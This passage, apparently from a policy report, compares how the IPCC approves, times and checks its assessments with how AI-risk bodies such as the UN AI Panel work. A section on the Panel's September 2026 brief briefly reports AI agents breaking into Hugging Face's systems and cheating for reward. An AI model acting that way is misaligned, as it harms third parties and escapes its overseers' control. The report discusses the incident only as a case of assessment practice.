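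Acceptance comes after approval, and authors may then still change the chapters where necessary to make them consistent with the summary. They have to list these changes in writing. The changes should be small, because governments are supposed to approve only sentences that agree with the chapters, but to an outsider it can look as though governments were rewriting the science.

IPBES has a similar process, in which governments approve the summary and accept the chapters. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, attributes the spread of this model to the IPCC's perceived success. She also cites a detailed study of approval at IPBES by Hughes and Alice Vadrot, who saw it, like approval at the IPCC, as a negotiation.

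### From the screen to the final wording

Hughes reports in *The Politics of Approval* that governments often receive the final draft only a day, and sometimes only an hour, before the session opens. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing a podium and a screen. The chair opens one passage at a time, and the authors responsible for it come to the podium to explain the evidence. Delegates then ask questions or propose different wording, and the chair presses them to be specific. The authors say whether each proposal is consistent with the chapters. When nobody else asks to speak, the chair takes the silence as consent and moves on.

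If a few governments still object, the chair sends them to a huddle, an informal talk at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group, which meets in its own room and is led by two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. A contact group can last for days. Delegates send photographs of a proposed wording to their capitals or phone a minister for instructions. The wording the group agrees on then goes back to the full session, where governments that did not attend the group can object again.

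The Saudi delegation did this in 1995, during the approval of the second assessment's volume on physical science. Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper and said that the Saudis could have raised their points in the contact group. Mohammad Al Sabban, who led the delegation, replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world". He withdrew the objection only when Saudi Arabia would have been the only country listed in a footnote of dissent.

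Consensus in these sessions means that no government still objects. A government that asks to have its disagreement recorded usually chooses to have it in the minutes rather than in a footnote, according to De Pryck, because delegates do not want their country named in the summary. Governments can also agree to delete the disputed passage.

In practice, authors can refuse new wording that the chapters do not support, because overruling them would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. They have no similar protection when governments want to delete a sentence that the chapters do support. In 2014, authors threatened to resign over a paragraph on climate justice and the delegates reached a compromise the next day, but authors cannot use that threat very often.

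Most governments play a small part in the approval. Hughes found that 104 of the 177 countries that had attended the approval of at least one synthesis report were represented by a single delegate, who cannot attend the plenary and a contact group at the same time. In the sixth assessment's three working group sessions, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. A larger delegation does not necessarily speak more. Japan's averaged 15 people but spoke much less than India's, which averaged fewer than three.

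### What happens to the text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts that governments received with the versions they approved, for all eight summaries of the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. Each summary grew by 17% to 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

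Part of this growth came before the sessions, when authors responded to governments' written comments. Mach and colleagues separated the two stages for one summary, from the 2014 volume on climate impacts. Authors made 598 of its 886 revisions before the session. The other 288 came during the session and accounted for nearly half of the added length. Before the session, authors worked mostly on clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. During the session, policy relevance accounted for 15% of the purposes the researchers assigned to revisions, up from 6% before, and adding missing examples and concepts also became more common.

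The researchers also used six measures of readability. The simplest, Flesch Reading Ease, depends only on the length of words and sentences. Four of the eight summaries improved on it during review and approval, and four got worse. The other five measures cover features such as how concrete the words are and how clearly sentences connect, which improved in most summaries. On several measures, the summaries were about as readable as professionally edited ones from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment, although they contained more abstract jargon.

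*Defogging Climate Change Communication* is less favourable. Based on the experience of one of its authors, who was a lead author of the IPCC's chapter on health, it suggests that authors avoid clear statements after long exchanges with governments and other critics. Mach and colleagues have much better evidence on readability, but their measures cannot detect whether a sentence has become vaguer, because a vague sentence can be short, well connected and easy to read.

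Christopher Field, one of Mach's coauthors, had co-chaired the working group whose 886 revisions they classified. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, he called the approval process "a little jewel". The team's inside knowledge helped them work out why authors had made each change, but it also gave them reason to judge the process kindly. Their category of "policy relevance" could include both an example that helps a ministry plan and a phrase that helps it negotiate.

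Their count of deletions depends less on judgement. In six of the eight summaries, fewer than 20 words were deleted for every 100 added. The exceptions were the 2007 summary on impacts, with 47, and the 2014 summary on mitigation, with 33. Both were approved in unusually tense sessions. Approval normally makes a summary longer, but when governments can't agree, they may cut material the authors thought important.

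### The income groups of 2014

The 2014 mitigation report had 235 authors, 16 chapters, more than 2,000 pages and a 33-page summary, according to Knopf (2014). Governments approved the summary in Berlin that April, while also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The authors' draft sorted countries into four income groups and showed the emissions of each.

These income groups were awkward because the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had divided countries into developed countries, which had targets for cutting emissions, and developing countries, which did not. Many developed countries wanted a new classification that would show how quickly emissions had grown in middle-income countries. Some developing countries with fast-growing emissions wanted to keep the old one. According to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, Saudi Arabia objected to the income groups with support from other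 countries.

A contact group met over three days and failed to agree. Governments then removed all the text and figures that used income groups. Hughes reports that they removed four figures, while Mach and colleagues counted three figures and ten panels. Governments also cut the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233.

The deleted material stayed in the full report. Governments do not edit that report or the Technical Summary line by line. One of the 2014 authors, a philosopher, recommended the Technical Summary in The Philosophers' Magazine (2014) as the "fuller and more reliable" of the two summaries. He regretted that its name puts people off, since it is not particularly technical.

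In July 2014, the journal *Science* published three articles in which report authors drew different lessons from the Berlin meeting. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx defended the outcome. According to Carbon Brief, Edenhofer said the authors' involvement had kept the summary consistent with the report and therefore "scientifically credible". In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he said the real difficulty was that facts and values are entangled. When countries are grouped by income, for example, the emissions figures are facts, but the choice of groups affects who appears responsible.

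David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi were more pessimistic. Victor told National Geographic (2014) that bodies which require consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics", and that he saw no way to fix this. His group's proposals included giving the chapters and the Technical Summary more prominence.

Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, argued against shielding the summary from governments. In their view, approval gives governments a sense of ownership and distinguishes the IPCC from the many other producers of technical reports. They wanted scientists and governments to talk earlier and more often.

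Edenhofer and Victor may both be right. Each sentence that governments kept in Berlin could be sound, even if the summary as a whole left out something they needed to know. Some evidence supports the remedy that Dubash and his co-authors propose. In the same assessment, governments approved a box relating the impacts findings to the aims of the UN climate convention, and it grew by a third during review and approval. They deleted a similar box from the synthesis summary. Since the two boxes covered much the same subject, the difference probably had something to do with how well the chairs and authors managed each session.

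But earlier discussion would not have been enough in Berlin. Governments had already argued about country groups years before the session, when they approved the report's outline. They understood the authors' point but disagreed about its consequences.

### One sentence in March 2023

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) records how governments changed individual sentences in the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report. According to one draft sentence, future carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuel infrastructure, such as power stations, would exceed the remaining "carbon budget" for 1.5°C, which is the amount the world can still emit before warming passes that level.

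Saudi Arabia proposed limiting the statement to infrastructure "without additional abatement", and delegates accepted this. The revised version that the authors presented on Sunday morning also no longer mentioned the larger budget for 2°C. Luxembourg and Germany asked why, and China opposed the deletion. Germany also thought the phrase about abatement came close to prescribing policy. The authors replied that a comparison with 2°C would need a separate statement and that the text was balanced. The United States and India, supported by Saudi Arabia, asked everyone to move on, and governments approved the sentence.

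The Saudi phrase is accurate and made the sentence more precise, because a power station that captures its carbon dioxide emits less. It also suits an oil exporter, since it directs attention towards capturing emissions and away from closing plants. Neither change made the sentence false, but removing the 2°C comparison made it less informative and is harder to defend, even though a later paragraph covered that budget.

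A dispute about renewable energy is a clearer example of weakened wording. Denmark, Norway and Germany wanted to add that solar and wind electricity was now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The authors instead suggested that keeping emission-intensive systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than replacing them, and governments approved that. This wording is weaker than what the three governments proposed, but not necessarily weaker than the authors' original draft.

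The session was due to end on Friday but went on until Sunday evening. More than 650 people from 135 countries had registered. By Saturday night, many delegates who could not change their flights had left, including many from developing countries. One delegate said that "the ones struggling the most are the ones that are leaving". The secretariat said it had offered to rearrange travel for developing countries' delegates with Saturday flights, and that some authors and Bureau members had accepted.

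Those absences soon affected the drafting. To settle a dispute over which regions to list, the authors proposed replacing "Africa, the least developed countries and small island states" with "developing countries". Norway and several others refused because many of the islands' delegates were no longer there to object. The authors then offered to restore the original list. The islands should not have had to rely on other delegations to defend their interests, as they did here.

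Fatigue sometimes helped the authors keep their wording. On Sunday, the United States and Saudi Arabia both asked to accept a headline statement as written, partly because so few delegates remained. IPCC chair Hoesung Lee admitted that no approval had ever finished on time. Any body that holds such sessions should therefore pay for flexible tickets and two extra nights for delegates who can't afford them.

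### Does approval bind governments?

Supporters of approval argue that a government cannot easily reject a sentence it has agreed to. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN climate summit that governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". De Pryck describes a general expectation that nobody will reopen an approved finding in the climate negotiations.

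There is only indirect evidence that approval gives the summary weight. Governments stay up all night negotiating the text, which they would be unlikely to do if they could ignore it. In the 2022 mitigation session alone, Saudi Arabia tried seven times to insert the word "unabated", presumably because it expected negotiators to use the text. After approving the 2018 report on 1.5°C, the United States had a statement added to the minutes that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. It would have had less need to do this if approval carried no weight.

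In the same case, however, the United States then helped to block the report at the UN climate conference. Approval seems to make a report a little harder to disown, but a determined government can still disown it. A better test would compare how governments treat approved and unapproved findings of similar strength, for example by tracing sentences from the IPCC's two kinds of summary through later negotiations.

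The evidence that governments weaken the text is more direct, but it is less one-sided than the Berlin story suggests. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six assessments and from newspapers. It found that the summaries for policymakers lean towards the more severe end of the Technical Summaries' ranges but stay within them. If governments regularly weakened the findings, one might expect the summaries to lean towards the milder end.

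Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, sees this result as evidence of bias in the IPCC and gives the size of the shift as 4–13% of the maximum possible. That is at most about a quarter of a point on the study's scale of −2 to +2. The study also cannot show whether approval caused the shift, because it compares finished documents. For example, authors may write a strong draft that governments then soften a little. Nor would the study count the Berlin cuts as weakening, because a deleted finding has no counterpart in the summary.

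*The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* analyzes governments' interventions on 574 statements from six IPCC summaries, and helps explain which findings are at risk during approval. The main division was between older industrial powers and emerging economies over how to share the burden of cutting emissions, not between large polluters and the countries most vulnerable to climate change.

That fits what happened in Berlin. The largest documented losses of content concern who caused the problem and who should act. Governments also sometimes lower the stated certainty of a physical finding, and one author reportedly walked out of a 2007 session over this, although accounts differ. A reader can probably trust an approved summary on how the climate is changing, but should look in the chapters for comparisons between countries.

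### What the AI bodies gain and lose

Neither the AI Safety Report nor the UN AI Panel needs governments to approve its text. Unlike IPCC authors, their authors can compare countries or discuss a particular company without asking anyone's permission, and they can publish quickly. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States alone could have delayed the UN AI Panel's brief on OpenAI.

The drawback is that no government has agreed to anything in either report, so a minister who dislikes a finding can dismiss it as the opinion of Bengio's team or of 40 academics. Officials also miss the chance to spend a week asking the authors exactly what the text means, which may be the most useful part of approval even when the text hardly changes.

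For now, this drawback is probably smaller for AI than for climate. Countries are not negotiating a global AI treaty on the scale of the Paris Agreement, so there are fewer occasions to hold a government to a sentence it approved, and governments would have fewer reasons to fight over the wording. The session could still be heated. In 1990, before the UN climate convention existed, the IPCC's physical scientists had a friendly approval meeting, but the session on the overall report ended at four in the morning with delegates shouting at each other on the podium.

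If governments act as they have when approving climate summaries, they would leave a general finding that safety tests are unreliable mostly unchanged, but dispute which countries' developers release the riskiest models, who controls the supply of advanced chips, and whose workers lose most. Developing countries would also have a strong interest in what the text says about access to AI. An AI body that wants some of the benefits of approval should therefore choose a procedure that protects comparisons between countries.

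### One sentence, five procedures

Suppose 100 governments are considering this sentence: "AI models that anyone can download give unskilled criminals substantial help in attacking hospital networks (high confidence)." Most of these models come from companies in Arvania, a fictional country. Arvania and 11 allies object, and the other 88 accept it. The sentence does not mention that the evidence comes from trials on copies of hospital networks, not from real attacks.

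| Procedure | Likely result | What Arvania has agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line approval by consensus | "AI models may help criminals attack some networks", or no sentence | The weaker sentence, or nothing |
| Comment without veto | The authors' sentence, with "in trials" added | Nothing |
| Government footnotes | The authors' sentence, with "in trials" added and Arvania's objection below it | The rest of the summary |
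| Two-thirds vote | The authors' sentence, with or without "in trials" | Nothing, since it lost the vote |
| Approval of headlines only | "Widely available AI models are making some cyberattacks easier", with the authors' sentence beneath | The headline |

Under line-by-line approval, Arvania could get the authors' sentence removed even without its allies, if it held out until Sunday and the other governments wanted to go home. The authors could still refuse a claim that the models give criminals no help, because the chapter contradicts it.

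If Arvania can comment but not veto, it has to persuade the authors. Its one good point is that the evidence comes from trials, and the authors should accept that point. The AI Safety Report already treats its Expert Advisory Panel in roughly this way. This procedure takes little time and probably produces the most accurate sentence, but Arvania can still reject the finding the next day.

A footnote would require Arvania to object in public. The Saudi retreat in 1995 suggests that a government may drop an objection if it would be the only one making it in print. Arvania would be less embarrassed if 11 allies joined it. A footnote could also mislead readers who assume that a government's objection must rest on evidence. The authors should therefore limit each footnote's length, require a citation and be allowed to reply in one sentence. If 100 governments each added a 50-word note, the summary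 would grow by 5,000 words, almost half the length of an average summary in the IPCC's fifth assessment.

A two-thirds rule prevents one government from blocking the text, but its effect depends on how the body counts abstentions. If 30 of the 88 governments content with the sentence abstained to avoid annoying Arvania, 58 would vote for it and 12 against. The sentence would have 83% of the votes cast, enough to pass, but the support of only 58% of the governments present, so it would fail if abstentions counted toward the total.

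Voting is more dangerous if governments can also amend the text. Many of them may depend on Arvania's free models, and 67 of them could vote to add that the models' benefits outweigh their risks, even if no chapter supports this. The Oxford proposal for a council of governments has this weakness. Any voting rule should preserve the authors' right to refuse additions that the chapters don't support.

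If governments approved only the headlines, they would have less text to negotiate, for example 15 sentences out of 300. The time needed would not fall by as much, because they would save their hardest arguments for the headlines. Important information could also drop out of the headlines. In the 2023 session, the reference to the 2°C budget disappeared from the headline, and readers had to look for it further down. In the invented case, a journalist who read only the headline would not learn that the models are free to download, the fact that matters most for regulation.

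The choice among these procedures may matter less than what happens when governments fail to agree. At the IPCC, a disputed passage can be dropped, which rewards governments that want it left out. An AI assessment body could set a deadline after which the authors' wording stands, with the objections printed beside it. A government would then gain nothing by delaying, and delegates who had to leave before the session ended would lose less by doing so.

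The most practical choice for the UN AI Panel is to let governments comment without a veto and to print short, signed objections in the annual report. Urgent briefs could omit the objections. The Panel could probably introduce this itself before its May 2027 report, because printing a government's objection gives that government no control over the text. Governments would not feel that they fully own the report, but one that passed up the chance to object would find it harder to complain later.

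## Keeping reports timely as AI changes

Each check on an assessment takes time, and the evidence about AI becomes dated in the meantime. Publishing quickly may leave in errors that reviewers would have caught, but by the time a slower report comes out, few people may still use the systems it accurately describes.

The IPCC completed its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, according to IISD's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). The last gap was nine years, though the cycle is usually described as five to seven. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* puts the length of the sixth cycle at nearly eight years. IPBES assessments take about three years. The two full editions of the AI Safety Report came out about a year apart. The UN AI Panel was the fastest, producing a preliminary report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members.

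Even a yearly report can be out of date on the day it appears. The first full AI Safety Report covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced that a model called o3 had done much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and abstract reasoning. The report came out on 29 January 2025 with a note from Bengio, who wrote that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought one of these results out of reach. The note was honest and useful, but Bengio wrote it after the cut-off that applied to everyone else, so it probably received less scrutiny than the rest of the report.

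### Ways to shorten the cycle

| Method | Example | Check that suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual editions | AI Safety Report | Long review rounds and government approval |
| Interim updates | The AI Safety Report's Key Updates of October and November 2025 | Comparison with the rest of the report |
| Thematic briefs | UN AI Panel, September 2026 | Outside review |
| Standing author teams | UN AI Panel, whose members serve three years | A fresh choice of authors for each report |
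| Dated evidence cut-off | AI Safety Report, 5 December 2024 | None for older evidence, but late additions may escape review |
| Continuously updated reviews | The World Health Organization's guideline on covid-19 drugs | Review of the whole text at once |

Interim updates probably improve timeliness the most for the work they take. Suppose a yearly report appears two months after its evidence cut-off. Its newest evidence is two months old at publication and 14 months old just before the next edition, an average of eight months. A short update halfway through the year, published one month after its own cut-off, reduces the average to four and a half months for the subjects it covers. Two full reports a year, each with the two-month delay, would average five months. The update does slightly better on those subjects with much less work, provided its writers label early evidence as low confidence.

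The drawback is that updates separate subjects that belong together. The first Key Update dealt mainly with new capabilities and the second with safeguards, so for about six weeks officials had a newer account of what models could do than of how to control them.

A standing team would save the IPCC a lot of time. Its seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, but it didn't select authors for the main volumes until August 2025. It spent part of those two years agreeing on outlines, which a standing team would still need. The drawback is that if a standing team underrates a risk in one edition, the same people have to correct it in the next, with no new members to challenge them.

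Medicine has gone furthest in keeping reviews current, through "living" systematic reviews in which researchers repeat their search for new studies at short intervals and change their conclusions when the evidence changes. For example, the World Health Organization advised against the drug remdesivir for hospital patients with covid-19 in November 2020, then in April 2022 suggested it for people with milder illness who were likely to end up in hospital. Living reviews work for drugs because trials of one drug measure much the same outcomes, so researchers can add new results to the old ones. Studies of AI agents are harder to combine because they often differ in the model, the test and even the definition of failure. A body that assesses AI risk could keep a living table of benchmark scores or incidents, but people would need to weigh the evidence afresh on questions such as whether humans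 could lose control of AI.

### The brief of September 2026

The UN AI Panel tried the fastest of these methods, a brief, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Panel dates the agents' activity to between May and July 2026 on its web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Its preliminary report was already out and its next report was not due until 2027, so only a brief could address the incident while governments were still deciding how to respond.

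The members drew on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, the research group that measures task lengths. METR's report dates from August, so the members had three to seven weeks to use it before they published their brief on 21 September. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security, and a brief published in November would have been too late for that audience.

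"Advance unedited version" is a routine UN label for a text that the organisation has not yet formally edited. The label does not indicate whether any outside scientist checked the findings, and the Panel's press release mentions no such review. The Panel promised to post updated versions at the same address and to list the earlier ones. That is good practice, though readers will also need a list of what changed.

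The members reduced the risk of publishing early by limiting what they claimed. They gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and they described safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options instead of recommending any. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was bolder in its press release, declaring that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, led with that claim the same day in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) and left out the Panel's statement that it was not predicting severe loss of control. Xinhua mentioned that the text was unedited, but its readers are unlikely to go back for a corrected version. A panel in a hurry should therefore have an outsider read the press release as well as the brief.

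The most detailed criticism came on 6 October, when Tucker and colleagues called the brief a dangerous precedent. One of their objections was to an inconsistency that an outside reader could have pointed out in an afternoon. The members said that words such as "cheat" did not imply humanlike minds, but they also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group, and likened the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. There was just enough time between METR's report and the leaders' meeting for five outside readers to review the brief over ten days.

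Review would have done less to address the critics' complaint that the Panel chose the wrong case, because it would have come after the members had written the brief. A panel that publishes briefs needs to decide in advance what justifies one, such as harm to a third party or evidence that contradicts its last report. The Hugging Face breach would easily have met the first test. If the Panel had published such a rule, critics could have argued about the rule instead of the members' motives.

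### The IPCC's dispute over dates

The UN AI Panel's members could choose their own publication date. At the IPCC, governments set the dates, and at six sessions since January 2024 they have failed to agree when the three main volumes of the seventh assessment should appear. They disagree over whether all three should be ready for the second global stocktake, which ends at a UN climate summit in late 2028. They have agreed that the synthesis report will follow in 2029 (Keating, 2026, *Q&A*).

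In October 2026, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the sixth of these sessions, in Addis Ababa, after a week of argument. By then, delegates had reduced seven options to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the remaining four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
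| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

These options are fairly similar, despite the long quarrel over them. The physical science volume would appear in spring 2028 under all of them, and the dates for the mitigation volume differ by at most ten months. None would deliver all three volumes before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed dates in February, March and April that would have met that deadline.

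Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time (Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Saudi Arabia exports oil and has an obvious interest in keeping a report on cutting emissions away from a climate summit. But its argument that small ministries cannot handle overlapping reviews is fair, given how few governments commented on the last mitigation summary. Poorer countries are also divided. IISD reports that at the March 2026 session, Burundi warned against underestimating the risks to scientific robustness, because vulnerable countries may base their adaptation plans on the results. Nepal said delay was itself hard on small delegations.

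The dispute then spread to the budget, because its size depends partly on when the IPCC holds its meetings. Governments could not agree on a budget in the October session either, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session describes a "serious funding crisis". Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had. Governments met again online in the first week of December and agreed on a partial budget. They postponed talks on the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

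Meeting online was quick but excluded people. More than 30 African countries had warned that electricity and internet connections were unreliable, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session.

Skea had said in April that the volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the postponement has already given the countries that wanted more time most of what they asked for, without their having to persuade the others. When a date needs consensus, countries that prefer a later one can delay the decision by continuing to negotiate. The UN AI Panel is better protected from this kind of delay because its mandate calls for a report every year and the Global Dialogue provides a deadline. Governments that want to slow it down would have to change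 the mandate or withhold money.

In 2017 the IPCC considered three ways of matching its cycle to the five-yearly stocktake: a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway, or the existing seven-year cycle with special reports for each stocktake. The task group could not agree on a recommendation. The AI bodies adopted Key Updates and thematic briefs, which resemble the second and third options, within about two years of starting work, probably because no plenary had to approve them.

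### Using AI to write assessments

Assessors could also save time by giving part of the work to AI. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) discusses what that would mean for the IPCC, whose last assessment covered tens of thousands of articles and ran to about 8,000 pages. All four authors are involved in the IPCC's seventh assessment, and one, Oliver Geden, is a vice-chair of its mitigation group.

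Producing an assessment report involves finding literature, evaluating it and explaining the finished report. AI agents could screen new papers continuously, draft and update chapters, produce charts and log each step for reviewers to inspect. Authors would then check text instead of writing it. Readers could put questions to an official chatbot, but two officials who asked the same question about melting permafrost might get slightly different answers, which would conflict with the assessment body's purpose of giving every government the same account.

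Buck and colleagues worry mainly that AI might be excellent at summarising literature and still undermine the process by which experts reach agreement. The IPCC's authority comes partly from hundreds of scientists in different disciplines reaching a shared understanding, and from governments then agreeing to the summary. Defending a sentence for a week against a colleague from another field prepares authors to tell a minister why they wrote "likely" and not "very likely". If they had approved a fluent draft in ten minutes, they probably couldn't explain the choice, and may not have noticed that two of the studies behind it disagree.

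This argument is reasonable but untested. The four scenarios are thought experiments that vary how much people trust AI and how much of the work it does. An assessment body could test the argument by having one team draft a chapter from scratch while another starts from an AI draft of the same chapter. Outside reviewers would count the errors in each, and the organisers would ask members of both teams to explain the main findings without notes. If the team that started from the AI draft did as well, the case for writing everything without AI drafts would be much weaker.

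Some of the risks are greater for assessments of AI than for those of climate. Agents confined to databases of peer-reviewed papers could miss some of the official reports and indigenous knowledge that the IPCC uses. For the UN AI Panel's September brief, they would have missed the company disclosures and METR's investigation, which were the main evidence about the incident. The companies that make the best tools are also the ones under assessment, which creates a conflict of interest. A panel that used an OpenAI model to summarise evidence about OpenAI would at least have to disclose this, and should repeat the work with a competitor's model.

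Refusing to use AI has drawbacks too. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers and 51% more to write them, so a ban on AI translation and editing would most hurt authors who are already underrepresented in assessments. Outsiders will also use AI whatever the panel decides. The paper describes "shadow" assessments, in which a group with an agenda runs the same literature through a model and publishes a rival report. A panel could answer such a report more easily if it had recorded why it weighed the studies as it did.

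The IPCC has no comprehensive policy on AI yet, and every government in the plenary would have to agree to one. Its working group on impacts already has an AI officer, and the support units are preparing AI guidance for the people writing the special report on cities. A panel on AI risk could begin by using AI to search the literature, translate and check references, where a person can verify the result quickly. Its members would still rate the evidence themselves, and would have more time to debate the ratings.

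## Checking whether an assessment is accurate, trusted and used

An assessment body can follow good procedures and still publish findings that prove wrong, that few people believe or that no government uses. Outsiders can check each outcome separately. Accuracy is easiest to check for climate assessments, because enough time has passed to compare early projections with what happened.

### The case that climate scientists are too cautious

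Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists are more likely to understate their conclusions than to exaggerate them, although sceptics often accuse them of exaggeration. In their view, scientists demand stronger evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one, because their profession values restraint and distrusts emotion. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". They drew on other researchers' comparisons of IPCC projections with later measurements, and on interviews they conducted with scientists who study the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

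Sea level is one of their main cases. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In the summer of 2007, Arctic sea ice shrank further than any of the models in that year's IPCC report had simulated. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, which could only make the projected warming too low. Permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

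The ice-sheet case shows how authors can arrive at a cautious number. By the time they wrote the 2007 report, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models predicted. The authors could have used the models with a warning, presented several rougher estimates, or described their figure as a probable minimum. Instead they left future changes in ice flow out of the figure, which Oppenheimer and others later criticised. Several authors told interviewers that this was the best judgement they could make. That may be true of the number, but calling it a probable minimum would have warned coastal planners without requiring an unsupportable forecast.

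Scientists also have reason to fear a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. No hole appeared, because the late winter was warmer than expected and did not produce the cloud particles on which much of the ozone destruction takes place. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped to discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones the IPCC published. If he was right, experts were privately more worried than their reports suggested, but this is one scientist's impression.

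Brysse and colleagues also report counter-examples. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, projected more warming and a greater rise in sea level than occurred. The IPCC made slightly stronger claims about hurricanes in 2007 than a group of ten experts did three years later. However, the cases are not a random sample, and some of the comparisons use much of the same data. Oppenheimer, one of the paper's four authors, had already criticised the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range.

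### What later measurements show

The most systematic check of temperature projections is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues. They tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, including those in the first three IPCC assessments. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

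A projection can be wrong because the modellers misunderstood the climate or because they misjudged future emissions. To separate these errors, the researchers compared warming with "forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. They divided the temperature change by the change in forcing, then multiplied by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This gives the warming each model implied for the same forcing.

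James Hansen's 1988 projection shows why the correction matters. His middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%, but forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than it did in reality. His model therefore produced roughly 21% too much warming for a given forcing (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21), which is within the margin of error. After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations. Two of the other three were too sensitive to forcing and one was not sensitive enough. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic error in either direction.

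Brysse's team also found that most IPCC temperature projections had been about right, so this contradicts the argument about caution less than it might seem to. Their stronger evidence for caution concerned sea level, where the record is more mixed.

Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* compares 30 years of measured sea-level rise with the projections in the IPCC's second assessment. PIK's *Projected sea-level rise may be underestimated* gives figures for the third assessment from a 2012 study. *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations* (Wang, Church and colleagues, 2021) tests the fifth assessment's sea-level projections against satellite and tide-gauge measurements for 2007 to 2018.

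| IPCC assessment | Projected rise | Measured rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (published 1996) | Almost 8 cm in 30 years | 9 cm | Slightly too low |
| Third (2001) | 2 mm a year | 3.2 mm a year | Much too low |
| Fifth (2013) | 3.8–3.9 mm a year | 3.7–4.0 mm a year | Matched |

The second assessment was right partly by luck. It underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, but its total was only about 1 centimetre too low, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 centimetre. Errors that cancel out over 30 years may not do so over a century, particularly if the ice sheets begin to melt faster.

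The close match for the fifth assessment covers only 12 years. Sea-level rise also appears to be accelerating faster than the IPCC projected for a world with rapid emission cuts, but the difference is not yet statistically significant.

Even the evidence on ice is mixed. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, an advocacy group, summarised a paper that found ice-sheet losses from 2007 to 2017 in line with the IPCC's most pessimistic projections (Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson, *Ice Sheet Loss from Greenland and Antarctica Track Worst-case IPCC AR5 Projections*). Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found that regional projections tended to overestimate the rise caused by water added to the ocean. That water comes from mountain glaciers and water stored on land as well as ice sheets, so both results could be correct. Regional projections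 of total sea level agreed with observations across 96% of the ocean's area.

These studies do not show that the IPCC consistently understates climate change. Its clearest underestimates involved ice loss, which scientists could not yet model well and the IPCC partly left out of its numbers. An outsider should therefore look for similar omissions in an AI report rather than assume that every estimate is too low.

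### Is consensus to blame?

Brysse and colleagues suggest that groups writing an assessment may be more cautious than individual scientists. Soon after the IPCC's 2007 report, several scientists published estimates of sea-level rise of up to two metres by 2100, far above the report's range. But these scientists used newer research, and nobody will know for decades which estimate was closer.

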